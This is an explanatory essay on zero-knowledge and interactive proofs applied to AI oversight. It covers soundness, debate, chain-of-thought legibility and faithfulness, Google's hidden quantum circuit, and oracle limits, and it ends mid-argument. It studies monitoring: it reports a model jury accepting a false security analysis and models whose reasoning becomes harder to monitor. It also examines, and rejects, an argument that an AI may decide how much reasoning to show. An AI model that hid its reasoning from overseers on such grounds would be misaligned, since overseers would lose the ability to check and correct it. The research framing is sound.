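# Zero-knowledge proofs and human understanding in the oversight of AI

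## What do soundness, zero knowledge and oversight by proof mean?

A zero-knowledge proof is a procedure that convinces someone of a claim without giving them any other information. Cryptographers developed the idea in the 1980s as part of the theory of interactive proofs, in which a checker with modest computing power questions a far more powerful party that may be lying. Researchers who study the oversight of AI have since borrowed from that theory because they face a similar problem. The people responsible for an AI system want grounds for relying on its answers when they cannot work out those answers themselves.

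*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) describes an AI system that reads an employee's medical records and drafts an assessment of whether the employee is fit to work at heights. The employer needs the conclusion but has no right to see the records, and only someone with medical training who has read them can confirm it. The paper's other example is an AI-designed drug molecule. A prospective business partner wants evidence that the molecule has the properties its designers claim, but the designers want to keep its structure secret.

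Both cases would be hard even without secrecy, but secrecy makes them harder. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) use the board game Go as an example in *AI safety via debate*. If AlphaZero, a program that plays Go at superhuman strength, proposes a move, only someone who plays about as well as AlphaZero can judge the move by looking at it.

### Provers, verifiers and witnesses

The prover, usually an AI system in AI oversight, makes a claim and tries to convince the verifier. The verifier checks the claim with less knowledge or computing power than the prover, and may be a person, a weaker model or a program. The overseer is the person or body that designs the check and acts on its result. If a hospital runs a small program to test a large model's output, the hospital is the overseer and the program is the verifier.

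A witness is the information that makes a claim checkable. *Verification in ML* (Kolli and Anand, 2026), a set of notes on an MIT lecture by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, illustrates this with factoring. To prove that 8,633 is the product of two primes, the prover sends 89 and 97, and the verifier multiplies them. When the numbers are hundreds of digits long, no method now in practical use can find the factors, but multiplying them still takes an instant. A weak verifier can therefore check a claim that only a strong prover could have established. The verifier also learns the factors, which is more than it needed to be convinced. In the medical case the witness is the employee's records, and in the drug case it is the structure of the molecule.

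*The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) defines an interactive proof by two conditions. Completeness means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim with probability close to 1. Soundness means that no prover can convince the verifier of a false claim, except with small probability. As claims get longer, the probability of error must fall below one over any polynomial in the length of the claim. The definition needs both conditions because a verifier could satisfy completeness alone by accepting every claim, or soundness alone by rejecting every claim.

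The soundness condition covers every strategy a prover might use, including strategies nobody has thought of, and it puts no limit on the prover's computing power. The verifier does not need to know what program the prover runs or what the prover's goals are. Goldwasser and her co-authors point out that the verifier has to trust only the randomness of its own coin tosses. If the verifier accepts, the claim is very probably true. A rejection means only that the prover failed to prove the claim, which may still be true.

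### Three colours and a hundred edges

A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with lines, called edges, joining some of them. A three-colouring gives each vertex one of three colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. Anyone can check a proposed colouring quickly, but nobody knows a fast method that finds one for every graph that has one. So a prover might know a colouring (the witness) that the verifier could not find, and might want to prove that it exists without revealing it.

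Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, give a protocol for this, which they first describe with locked boxes. Each round goes as follows:

1. The prover shuffles the three colours at random (all the reds might become blue, the blues green and the greens red), writes each vertex's new colour on a slip, and locks each slip in a box that bears the vertex's number. The verifier gets the boxes without the keys.
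2. The verifier picks one edge at random.
3. The prover hands over the keys to the two boxes at the ends of that edge.
4. The verifier opens them. If the colours are the same, it rejects the claim and stops. If they differ, the next round begins, with a fresh shuffle and fresh boxes.

A prover with a real colouring passes every round, which gives completeness. If a graph has 100 edges and no three-colouring, at least one edge must fail the test whatever the prover puts in the boxes. The verifier picks a failing edge with probability at least 1/100, so a cheating prover passes a single round with probability at most 0.99. One round is useless as evidence, but the verifier chooses afresh each time, so the probabilities multiply. A cheating prover passes all of 1,000 rounds with probability at most 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. An overseer who wants the risk below one in a million needs 1,375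 rounds. Goldreich and his co-authors set the number of rounds at the square of the number of edges, here 10,000, which brings the bound under e⁻¹⁰⁰.

In 1,000 rounds the verifier opens each edge about ten times on average, but it cannot piece the colouring together because the prover shuffles the colours afresh each round. If vertex 7 is red in one round and vertex 8 is red in the next, this is no evidence that they share a colour in the prover's original colouring. In each round the verifier sees only a pair of different colours, drawn at random. Without the shuffle, the verifier would learn the whole colouring once it had opened every edge.

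On a computer, a commitment scheme replaces the boxes. It lets a sender send a value in sealed form. The scheme is hiding, meaning the recipient cannot read the value before the sender opens it, and binding, meaning the sender cannot change the value after sending it. The colouring protocol's soundness depends on binding, because a prover who could change a colour after hearing which edge the verifier had picked could pass every check.

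### What "zero knowledge" means

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff defined precisely what it means for the verifier to learn nothing from those pairs of colours. Their definition uses the verifier's view, which consists of every message sent in either direction and the verifier's own coin tosses. A proof is zero knowledge if, whenever the claim is true, the verifier could have produced such a view efficiently without the prover. The procedure that produces it is called the simulator. It has no access to the witness, so nothing in its output can have come from the witness.

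For the colouring protocol, the simulator guesses which edge the verifier will choose. It puts two different random colours in the boxes at the ends of that edge, fills all the other boxes with junk, and lets the verifier choose. About one time in 100, the guess is right. The simulator then opens the two boxes and keeps the round, and the junk doesn't matter because the other boxes stay closed. Otherwise it discards the attempt, resets the verifier to its state at the start of the round, and tries again. A convincing record of 1,000 rounds takes about 100,000 attempts, which is little work for a computer.

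A cheating prover cannot use the same trick, because it must send the boxes before it learns the verifier's choice and cannot reset a real verifier. This is why soundness and zero knowledge can hold together. It also means that the record of a zero-knowledge proof convinces only the verifier who took part. Scientific American's *Where's Waldo?* illustrates this with a film of the exchange, which a sceptic could dismiss as staged.

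In symbols, let P be the prover, x the claim, V′ any efficient verifier, and h whatever V′ already knows. The protocol is zero knowledge if for every V′ there is an efficient simulator S such that

View(P, V′; x, h) ≈ S(x, h)   for every true claim x.

The sign ≈ means that no efficient test can tell the two sides apart. Any such test outputs "real" with almost the same probability on a real view as on a simulated one, and the difference between the two probabilities shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in the length of x.

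The definition covers every V′ because a verifier may cheat too. Goldwasser and her co-authors describe a protocol in which the verifier sends the prover numbers it has generated at random, and the prover sorts them into two kinds. A verifier that follows the rules already knows how the numbers will be sorted, so it learns nothing. But a cheating verifier can send the number 42 and learn which kind it is, which it may have had no quick way to find out alone. The authors therefore do not count this protocol as zero knowledge, and they build a different one.

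In this definition, a verifier gains "knowledge" if it becomes able to compute something that it could not have computed efficiently before. The definition does not cover whether anyone understands why the claim is true. The Scientific American article says that "certainty does not require understanding," although a proof in the ordinary sense usually shows both that a claim is true and why.

Zero-knowledge proofs also differ from written proofs in form. In *Gödel in Cryptography*, Ilango uses the example of Alice, who wants to convince Bob that his Sudoku has a solution without spoiling it for him. A written solution would be a single message, and no such message could exist for a puzzle without a solution. But in classical zero knowledge, the parties have to interact or rely on some trusted arrangement made beforehand, and the verifier has to accept a small chance of error.

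### Scalable oversight and debate

Scalable oversight means methods that let people or weaker models supervise AI systems on tasks they could not do, or fully check, themselves. In the version that Chiesa and colleagues study, the AI system is the prover, and the claim to be proved is that its output would pass an agreed check. That check might require asking a physician many questions or running many laboratory tests. The aim is for the verifier to do much less work than the full check and still establish that the output would pass it.

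Debate is one such method. Two AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Irving and colleagues base the method on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

Both borrow from interactive proofs, and the soundness condition is one reason. An overseer who does not know whether an AI system is honest would like a check that works either way, and soundness is a precise statement of that wish. (Debate needs an extra assumption, namely that one of the two debaters argues honestly.)

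The other reason is that a weak verifier can check far more by asking questions than by reading. In the Scientific American article, a man says he can see a difference between two balls that look the same green to everybody else. He has no document that would prove it, but a sceptic can test him by mixing the balls behind her back, showing him one and asking which it is. A bluffer would guess right half the time, and would get 30 right answers in a row less than once in a billion tries.

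Complexity theory has a general result of this kind. Letting a verifier toss coins and ask questions, instead of only reading a written proof, expands what it can check from NP, the class of claims with a short witness, to PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and any amount of time. Researchers believe PSPACE is much larger than NP. Irving and colleagues draw the same comparison between judging an answer directly and judging a debate, replacing the human judge with a fast algorithm. They call the result only an analogy.

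### Four things an overseer might want

The most obvious requirement for an answer is that it be correct. An answer is correct if its claim is true, regardless of how the system reached it or whether anyone can follow the reasons. Completeness and soundness concern only correctness.

An overseer might also want reasoning. Many current models write out a chain of thought, a stretch of working in ordinary language, before they give a final answer. Legibility is how easily a given reader can follow and check a piece of reasoning, so a proof that is legible to a number theorist may not be legible to a civil servant. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, use the word more narrowly, for whether a person can read and follow the text. They score it from 0 (gibberish, or a different language from the question) to 4 (easy to follow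 throughout). They separately score coverage, which is whether the text contains every step that the reader would need to reach the answer. A checker needs both, because a readable summary can leave out the hard step, and a complete derivation can be written in a code that the checker can't read.

Legible reasoning can be wrong. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), language models looked for security holes in computer code. One model reported that null characters, which mark the end of a piece of text in memory, would make the program reserve too little space and write past the end of it. A jury of three other language models, which had the code and a reference answer, unanimously accepted the analysis. Human reviewers rejected it because the functions that measure the text and the functions that copy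 it all stop at the same marker.

Faithfulness is how closely a model's stated reasoning matches the process that produced its answer. A model might reach its answer one way and write down another, as a person might decide on instinct and find reasons later. Li and colleagues count a step as faithful only if the model's internal activity represents that step and the representation helps to cause the output. They looked for evidence of this by suppressing the internal signal associated with "this code has a vulnerability". The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random signals. They treat this modest difference as evidence about faithfulness, not a demonstration of it. Emmons and colleagues think nobody can yet measure faithfulness directly, because nobody can fully read a model's internal computation as reasoning.

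Reasoning can stay readable while it becomes less informative about what a system is doing. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) treats readability and faithfulness separately, and collects what developers had disclosed by mid-October 2026. Google DeepMind described the chain of thought of its Gemini 4 Argon model as still legible, but harder to monitor than that of earlier models. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra can complete a much wider range of tasks without a chain of thought than its predecessors could. On those tasks there may be no written reasoning to assess.

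Transferred understanding is what a person can afterwards explain, predict or solve without help because of the AI's explanation. It is a property of the person, whereas correctness is a property of the answer, and legibility and faithfulness are properties of the reasoning. A test of it has to take place when the person no longer has access to the AI system. After 1,000 rounds of the colouring protocol, the verifier is almost certain that the graph has a three-colouring but is no better able to colour it than before. If the prover had sent the colouring, the verifier could colour that graph but perhaps no other. A verifier who had learned how the prover found the colouring could try to colour another graph without help.

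## Do the zero-knowledge theorems show that an answer can be certified while its reasoning stays hidden?

The colouring protocol proves claims about graphs. Two theorems from the 1980s extend it to almost every claim a program can check. These theorems are the main reason to think an overseer could rely on an AI system's answer without seeing the reasoning behind it.

### The two theorems

Three-colouring is NP-complete, which means that a quick mechanical procedure can turn any claim in NP, the class of claims with a short witness, into a graph that has a three-colouring exactly when the claim is true. Anyone who holds the witness can convert it into a colouring. To show that a large Sudoku has a solution, a prover can build the matching graph, convert the solution into a colouring, and go through the rounds with the locked boxes. The verifier builds the same graph from the puzzle, so it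 knows that the boxes concern the right claim.

Goldreich and colleagues used this method to prove that every NP claim has a zero-knowledge proof if one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Multiplying two large primes seems to be one example. Cryptographers can use any one-way function to build a commitment scheme, the digital version of the locked boxes. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, though much of everyday cryptography would fail if they did not.

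NP includes claims about mathematical proofs as well as puzzles. "This theorem has a proof of at most 10,000 lines in this formal system" is an NP claim, because a program can check the lines one by one. Blum (1986), in *How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It*, pointed out that a mathematician could therefore give highly convincing evidence of knowing a proof without revealing any of it. Laufer, Ozdemir and Boneh later built zkPi, which does this for proofs written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. zkPi handles only part of Lean's logic.

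The other theorem concerns claims that may have no short witness at all. Ben-Or, Goldreich and colleagues, in *Everything provable is provable in zero-knowledge*, showed in 1988 that every claim with an interactive proof also has a zero-knowledge one, if secure encryption exists. Goldreich (2003) notes that any commitment scheme is enough for the conversion. The standard method works like this:

1. Start from an interactive proof in which the verifier does nothing but toss coins and announce the results. (Every interactive proof has an equivalent in this form.)
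2. The prover works out its answer to each toss, but sends a commitment to the answer instead of the answer itself.
3. At the end, the prover claims: "the answers I have sealed, together with the coins you tossed, would have made you accept."
4. That claim has a short witness, namely the answers and the keys that open them. It is an NP claim, so the prover can prove it in zero knowledge.

Interactive proofs cover all of PSPACE, so zero-knowledge proofs do too. The NP theorem matters more in practice for AI oversight, because a prover who already has the witness for an NP claim can run the colouring protocol on an ordinary computer. The prover in a general interactive proof may need more computing time than any real machine could provide.

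### The price of secrecy

Zero knowledge generally requires accepting a small chance that a false claim will pass. Suppose a zero-knowledge proof had perfect soundness, so that no false claim could ever pass. The verifier could then run the simulator alone and check the record it produced. A convincing record would mean the claim was true, because false claims would have no convincing records. If the claim was true, the simulator would almost always produce a convincing record. The verifier could therefore settle the matter without a prover. Goldreich and colleagues report the general result that zero-knowledge proofs with no error on false claims exist only for claims that a fast program with access to random numbers could already recognise as true.

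Ilango relaxed the definition in a way that effectively removes this obstacle. His version replaces the requirement that a simulator exist with the weaker requirement that a given logical system have no reasonably short proof that none exists. Under some further unproven assumptions, the prover can then send a single message with perfect soundness, and the scheme keeps every security property of ordinary zero knowledge that someone could test by staging an attack. Perfect soundness usually adds little for an overseer, though, because a one-in-a-billion chance of error is rarely the weak point of a scheme.

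It matters more whether soundness depends on a limit to the prover's abilities. The protocol that Goldreich and his co-authors describe is sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power, and only its secrecy depends on the cryptography. Someone who broke the encryption in twenty years could open the old boxes and read the colouring, but the claim would still have been true. Other schemes, which cryptographers call arguments, can keep the secret for good but are sound only against provers who cannot break the cryptography. Many of the fast systems in use today are arguments. An overseer worried about AI systems far more capable than today's has some reason to care about the difference.

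### From the theorems to hidden reasoning

Joe Kilian, a cryptographer who co-authored the 1988 result, wrote in *Interactive Proofs with Provable Security against Honest Verifiers* that interactive proofs seem to let us "divorce the transfer of confidence from the transfer of knowledge". This suggests the following argument about AI oversight.

1. If a check is sound, a false answer will almost never pass it, whatever the AI system does.
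2. For any claim that has such a check, there is another check that is sound and also zero knowledge.
3. In a zero-knowledge check, the verifier learns nothing except that the claim is true, so it does not learn the AI system's reasoning.
4. An overseer can therefore rely on an answer without seeing the reasoning.
5. So reliable oversight does not need reasoning that people can see, and an AI system can decide for itself how much to show.

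The argument holds as far as the fourth step, for claims of the right kind. It refutes the belief, which many people would find natural, that nobody can be sure of an answer without being shown the grounds for it. Anyone who wants AI systems to show their reasoning therefore needs another reason, at least where someone can write the check as a program.

That condition excludes many claims. "This code never writes past the end of this block of memory" can be turned into a claim about a program's behaviour, but "this employee is fit to work at heights" depends on what a physician would conclude from the records. The theorems don't cover a check that has to consult a physician, and Chiesa and colleagues prove that, in general, no zero-knowledge protocol exists for checks that consult an outside source.

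Even for checks that are ordinary programs, the fifth step doesn't follow. The theorems show that some sound schemes hide everything but the truth of the claim. Other sound schemes hide nothing. For example, the prover can send the colouring itself, and the verifier can reject it unless the two ends of every edge have different colours. This check is perfectly sound, so soundness gives an overseer no reason to prefer the locked boxes. An overseer would need some other reason, such as protecting an employee's privacy or a company's trade secret.

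Zero knowledge is defined for a fixed prover and must hold against every possible verifier, whereas soundness is defined for a fixed verifier and must hold against every possible prover. Goldreich and colleagues call zero knowledge "a property of the predetermined prover", meaning the program that the protocol's designer wrote for the prover to run. The idea that the AI system may choose what to show therefore also gets the definition backwards. The property protects the secret's owner from a verifier who tries to learn more from the exchange than it should.

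The zero-knowledge guarantee doesn't protect against a prover that departs from its program. An AI system that was supposed to run a zero-knowledge protocol about an employee's health could attach the medical records to its first message without violating any theorem. An overseer can also write a protocol that requires the prover to send its working. An AI system that withholds the working will then fail the check, just as a prover in the colouring protocol fails if it won't hand over the keys. The theorems leave whoever designs the check free to decide how much of its working an AI system should show.

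### Three things a proof can certify

"Certifying an AI's answer" can mean any of three claims, and one can be true of an answer without the others being true.

One is that the answer is right. "This graph has a three-colouring" is a claim about the graph, and it can be true even if nobody has found one.

A zero-knowledge proof can also show that the prover holds a witness. Scientific American gives an example from *Where's Waldo?*, the picture books in which the reader has to find one small figure in a crowd. A friend who says she has found Waldo lays a very large cloth over the book, shifts the book about underneath, and cuts a hole just big enough to show his face. The sceptic already knew that Waldo was on the page, and now learns that the friend knows where he is. Similarly, every whole number above 1 has prime factors, so a proof that a 600-digit number has some would be useless, but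 a proof that the prover knows them could be very useful. Cryptographers count the prover as knowing the factors if someone who could rerun it from a saved state would be able to get the factors out of it.

The remaining claim is about where an answer came from. A hospital might pay for a model that a regulator has tested, and then worry that the supplier is answering its questions with a cheaper one. Kolli and Anand describe this sort of client, who can send questions to a model but cannot look inside it. With a zero-knowledge proof of inference (inference is the running of a trained model on an input), the supplier first publishes a commitment *c* to the model's weights, the numbers that training has set. For each question *x* and answer *y* it then proves:

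"I hold weights *w* that match the commitment *c*, and the model with weights *w*, run on *x*, gives *y*."

The weights are the witness, and they stay secret. The supplier has to prove that it holds matching weights, not only that such weights exist, because *c* may be a short fingerprint that many different sets of weights would match. If the model's output is partly random, the statement also has to fix the random numbers used.

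Chiesa and colleagues list systems of this kind for image-recognition networks and large language models, and others that prove how a developer trained a model. They also cite ZkAudit, which audits private models and private training data, and OATH, which certifies that a model's decisions meet a fairness standard without exposing the model or its users' data. In each case the auditor must be able to write the standard as an ordinary computation.

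A proof of inference is not evidence that the answer is right. In the study by Li and colleagues, a model reported a security hole that did not exist. Its developer could have attached a valid proof of inference to that report, but the proof would have shown only that the model produced it.

These proofs also don't show the overseer how the model reached its answer. A proof of inference covers every multiplication the model carried out, but it establishes only that the multiplications took place, and the verifier sees none of them. If the output includes a chain of thought, the proof certifies that this model wrote those words in response to this question, but not that they faithfully describe how it reached its answer.

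### A quantum circuit that Google kept back

In March 2026 Google's quantum computing group used a zero-knowledge proof to support a claim about a quantum attack without publishing the attack itself. Bitcoin and many other systems depend on elliptic curve cryptography, which a large enough quantum computer could break. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) reported that such an attack would need far less computing than earlier work had suggested. The group wanted to warn the people who run these systems, but thought it had become imprudent to publish the circuit, the sequence of quantum operations that the attack would use. They also didn't want to announce the figures without support, because unsubstantiated warnings can themselves damage confidence in a currency.

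So they proved that they have a "classical reversible circuit of a specified size" that correctly performs point addition, the step of the attack that takes the most computation, on most inputs. They wrote a program that tests the secret circuit on about 9,000 random inputs, then proved in zero knowledge that the circuit had passed. They published a digital fingerprint of the circuit, and the program derived the random inputs from the circuit, so the team could not pick easy ones.

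This is a carefully limited claim about holding a witness. A circuit that failed on one input in a hundred would have a chance below 10⁻³⁹ of passing 9,000 independent tests, but one that failed on one input in 10,000 would pass about two times in five. The tests therefore support the claim that the circuit works on most inputs, but not that it works on all of them. Babbush and his co-authors say that working on most inputs is enough for the attack.

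The publicized figures depend on much more than the proof covers. The paper estimates that a machine with fewer than half a million physical qubits (the basic units of quantum hardware) could break a key in about nine minutes. To reach this estimate, it works out the resources needed for the whole attack from those needed for point addition, then assumes an error rate of one in a thousand and a control system that reacts within ten microseconds. These steps are in ordinary prose and arithmetic, which readers have to assess as they would in any other paper. The certified part, with its hidden witness, is one step in an argument that is otherwise open to inspection.

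Babbush and colleagues acknowledge that the wording of their claim also discloses two facts about their method: the circuit is a classical reversible one, and the larger attack uses a known shortcut called windowed arithmetic. They regard neither as surprising. Zero knowledge limits what a verifier learns beyond the claim, but whoever words the claim decides how much the claim itself reveals.

The first version of the proof also had a fault. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) reports that the security company exploited errors in Google's checking program to make it accept a false claim. Google corrected the program, and Babbush and colleagues noted in their revised version that the fault had affected the proof's soundness. Trail of Bits says that Google's scientific claims stand.

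The underlying cryptography worked. It guaranteed that the program had accepted a secret input, which was true. But the theorem's "claim" is whatever the program checks, and the program did not quite check what it was meant to check. Examining the false proof would not have exposed the error, because the proof was indistinguishable from one of a genuine improvement. If the circuit had been published, a specialist could have examined that too and might have noticed that something was wrong. When the witness is secret, the assurance depends entirely on the program. Outsiders found this error because Google had published the program, which suggests that a scheme for hiding an AI system's reasoning should at least make the checking program public.

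Trail of Bits' author says he cannot tell whether Google was right to withhold the circuit, because he would have to know what is in it to judge. An overseer who certifies one property of a hidden object may well have other questions about it later, and the proof will not help answer them.

The secret lasted about two months. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026), who co-wrote the Google paper, describes what happened. André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the Inria centre in Rennes, published a method for building circuits that need similar resources, with a slightly lower count of the most resource-intensive operation. He had worked it out from the Google team's earlier papers, which contained the key technique in another setting.

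The proof was zero-knowledge, meaning that it let a verifier do nothing it couldn't have done just by knowing that the claim was true. But that knowledge can itself be valuable. Gidney thinks that knowing a solution exists is sometimes enough to find it, because it removes the worry that the search is hopeless, and that announcing a secret draws many more people to the problem. He now thinks that researchers should publish such results openly. His reasons apply best to small fields where other experts are close to the same result. If a hospital proved something about a patient's medical records, by contrast, the records would not become easier to guess.

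### Knowledge without understanding, and the reverse

The cryptographic definition of knowledge works well for keeping secrets, but a verifier can gain knowledge in this sense without a person gaining understanding, and the reverse can also happen.

| | The person understands more afterwards | The person understands no more than before |
|---|---|---|
| **The verifier gains knowledge in the cryptographic sense** | The prover sends a two-page proof of a theorem that nobody had been able to prove, and the reader follows it. | The prover sends a formal proof several million lines long. A program checks every line, and nobody can follow it. |
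| **The verifier gains no such knowledge** | The prover sends the shortest route through a road network, with the working. | The prover goes through 1,000 rounds of the colouring protocol. |

The proof of several million lines discloses all of the prover's reasoning, and anyone with a computer can confirm that each line follows from earlier ones. Yet a reader may still be unable to say why the theorem is true, or to prove a slightly different one. Some of the Lean proofs that AI systems wrote in 2026 raise this problem in practice. If an overseer demanded only that an AI system disclose its full working, a proof like this would meet the demand.

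The prime factors of a 600-digit number are a smaller example of the same point. They are very valuable knowledge, since no verifier could have found them, but they are just two long numbers with nothing in them to understand.

The road network is the less obvious case. Suppose it is 4 km from A to B, 2 km from A to C, 1 km from C to B, 5 km from B to D and 8 km from C to D. A prover claims that the shortest way from A to D is 8 km, and explains as follows. The town nearest to A is C, at 2 km. From C it is 1 km more to B, so B is 3 km from A by way of C, which is shorter than the 4 km direct road. From B it is another 5 km to D, for a total of 8 km. Going straight from C to D would bring the total to 10 km.

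A computer can quickly work all this out for any map. A simulator could therefore have produced the route and the explanation without the prover's help, so by the cryptographic definition the prover has revealed nothing. Goldreich and colleagues observe that when a verifier can quickly settle a claim by itself, the prover doesn't need to send anything, and the result still counts as a zero-knowledge proof. But somebody who reads the explanation has learnt the way to D and that the direct road to B is a mistake, and may have picked up a method that works on other maps. A test with a new map and no access to an AI system would detect this transferred understanding.

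An ordinary newspaper Sudoku belongs in the same cell. A laptop solves a puzzle of that size in well under a second, so if we treat Bob, in Ilango's example, as having a laptop, Alice could send him the whole solution without revealing anything in the formal sense, even though it would spoil his puzzle.

The mismatch arises because the definition compares the verifier with an efficient program, and a person is much slower than one. A computer finds the shortest route on a map with a million junctions in about a second. A person who spent ten seconds on each junction would need nearly four months without sleep. An AI system can therefore explain to people, at any length they like, whatever a program could quickly work out from the claim alone, and the protocol containing that explanation remains zero knowledge.

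## Does the result survive when the check depends on human judgment?

Both theorems in the last section apply to checks that someone can write in full as a program. Nobody has a program that computes what a physician would conclude from an employee's records. Theorists therefore model the physician as an oracle, a source of answers that the parties to a protocol can query but not inspect.

The same model covers laboratory experiments and searches of the web. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) uses the example of a long legal contract written by a language model. Only human judgment can settle whether each passage is right, and it would cost too much to have a person read the whole contract each time feedback is needed in training.

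Formally, an oracle is a fixed function f that both the prover and the verifier can query. It returns the same answer f(q) to a question q no matter who asks. Real physicians make mistakes, change their minds and can be persuaded. The model leaves all of that out, so the remaining difficulties arise only because nobody can see how the judge reaches its answers.

A result relativises if it still holds when all parties can query an arbitrary oracle. In *Relativization*, Hartmanis, Chang and colleagues trace the concept to a 1975 paper by Baker, Gill and Solovay. The theorem that interactive proofs cover all of PSPACE does not relativise.

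### A question the physician cannot answer

The proof of that theorem turns logic into arithmetic. "Yes" becomes 1, "no" becomes 0, "A and B" becomes A × B, "not A" becomes 1 − A, and "A or B" becomes 1 − (1 − A)(1 − B). The arithmetic matches the logic whenever A and B are 0 or 1, but it also works for other numbers, and the verifier relies on this. The prover makes claims about totals over too many cases for the verifier to add up. The verifier tests these claims by evaluating the formula at numbers chosen at random from a very large range. A false claim corresponds to a different polynomial from the true one, and two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so a random point almost always exposes the false claim.

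The verifier may therefore have to evaluate the check at a point such as A = 17, B = 5. Suppose A stands for "the employee has had a blackout in the past year" and B for "a specialist has since cleared the employee". The verifier would have to ask the physician whether someone is fit for work if the answer to the blackout question is 17 and the answer to the clearance question is 5.

Someone who knew all the physician's ordinary judgments could calculate a reply. If the physician rejects only employees who have had a blackout and have no clearance, the formula 1 − A(1 − B) matches all four possible judgments, and it equals 69 when A = 17 and B = 5. But being sure of the formula requires all four judgments. With 100 yes-or-no facts about the employee, it would require 2¹⁰⁰ judgments, or about 10³⁰. A prover with unlimited computing power could do the calculation, but the verifier would have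 no way to check it.

This shows only that one method of proof fails, and another might still work. Chang, Chor and colleagues ruled out that possibility for almost all oracles in *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* (1992). They proved that, for these oracles, interactive proofs with a single prover do not cover all of PSPACE, or even all of co-NP. Co-NP is the class of claims that something has no witness, such as "No molecule passes every one of these tests."

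Debate, by contrast, does relativise. Any PSPACE problem can be set up as a game in which one debater moves for the claim and the other against it. The verifier works out the winner from the final position. Every move is an ordinary yes-or-no choice, so any question the verifier has to ask the physician to work out the winner is one that a physician can answer. Chen and colleagues conclude that adding a second, competing prover recovers what a single prover loses.

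They also quote a general rule from the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, that an interactive proof result must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. The team proposed this in 2025 as a heuristic, and it has several limits:

- The team did not define exactly what it would count as a result that doesn't relativise. Someone may find a useful exception, which would be welcome, because methods that don't relativise are often stronger.
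- The rule is for settings where something like a person does the checking. If a program can do it, other techniques are available.
- A result that relativises may still be useless in practice. Giving everyone the same oracle represents the limits of human intuition, but not the limits of the AI system's own intuition.

### Saving the judge's time

Overseers want to put fewer questions to the judge than the full check would. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, proved that a single prover cannot make this possible in general. Their proof uses a random oracle, which answers each new question with independent random bits and gives the same answer if the question is repeated. For some checks that take t steps, the number of questions the verifier must itself ask grows in proportion to t. This holds even if the prover and verifier can exchange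 many messages and the protocol only has to resist cheating provers with limited computing power.

The argument relies on a cheating prover that runs the honest prover's program on slightly false information. Suppose a contract has 1,000 passages, and the verdict on the whole contract depends on the judgment of every passage. The cheating prover picks a passage at random, reverses its judgment, and lets the honest program continue. The verifier receives the same messages as it would if the reversed judgment were genuine. It can detect the change only by asking about that passage, so if it asks about 100 of the 1,000, it will miss the change nine times in ten.

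Barbara and colleagues proved another limit for claims with a witness. The prover's messages cannot in general be much shorter than the witness, even if the verifier may ask any polynomial number of questions. Messages this long can still hide the witness. In the colouring protocol, for example, the prover sends far more data than the colouring contains, but the verifier learns nothing about the colouring.

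Debate avoids the limit on questions by assuming that one debater is honest. Chen and colleagues avoid it with a single prover if a few wrong answers from the judge would not change the verdict, or if the oracle is itself a low-degree polynomial. The standard way of extending a database to such a polynomial provides answers at points like 17, but no such polynomial is available for a physician.

### A table with a row of zeros

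Chiesa and colleagues set aside the aim of saving time. An employer might be willing to spend as long as the full check takes, or longer, if that kept the medical records private. So they asked whether privacy alone was possible. The claims they consider have the form

there is a w such that Dᶠ(x, w) = 1.

In the medical example, w is the employee's records and f is the physician. D is the agreed check, in which the physician answers questions about the records, and it accepts if the answers support the conclusion. The public part, x, contains the conclusion and something that identifies the employee. Without that identification, the claim would be almost worthless, because the AI system could use a healthier colleague's records.

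They proved that for some checks of this form, no protocol can be complete, sound and private at once. The result is strong because it holds even when the requirements are weak. The protocol only has to resist cheating provers with limited computing power, and the verifier may run for any polynomial amount of time. The privacy requirement is witness hiding, which lets the verifier learn a good deal about the witness, but not enough to produce a full one. When witnesses are hard to find unaided, every zero-knowledge protocol is also witness hiding, so the result rules out zero knowledge too.

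The check they used concerns a table of random zeros and ones with 2ᵐ rows and m columns. Each row has an m-bit label, and a party reads an entry by sending the oracle the row's label and the column number. The claim is that some row contains only zeros, and the witness is that row's label. In the drug example, each label is a molecule's structure, each column is a laboratory test, and a zero means that the molecule passed. The claim is then that some molecule passes every test, and nobody can request a test without saying which molecule to test.

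With m = 3 there are eight rows. Here is one possible table, along with a version in which someone has overwritten row 101:

| Row label | Real table | Table with row 101 overwritten |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 1 0 1 | 1 0 1 |
| 001 | 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 |
| 010 | 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 |
| 011 | 1 1 0 | 1 1 0 |
| 100 | 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 |
| 101 | 1 0 0 | **0 0 0** |
| 110 | 1 0 1 | 1 0 1 |
| 111 | 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 |

Each row has a 1/8 chance of being all zeros, so the chance that no row is all zeros is (7/8)⁸, or about 0.34. For larger tables, this chance approaches about 0.37, so the claim is false for more than a third of all tables.

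With eight rows, a verifier could read all 24 entries and would not need a prover. With m = 100, there are about 10³⁰ rows, and a verifier who read a billion of them would have less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of finding a row of zeros. So a verifier who has the label of such a row must have got it from the prover.

Now suppose that somebody has a complete and sound protocol for this check, and that the real table has no row of zeros.

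1. A cheating prover picks a label at random, say 101, and runs the honest prover's program with 101 as the witness. When the program reads an entry in row 101, the cheat changes the answer to 0. It passes on all other answers unaltered.
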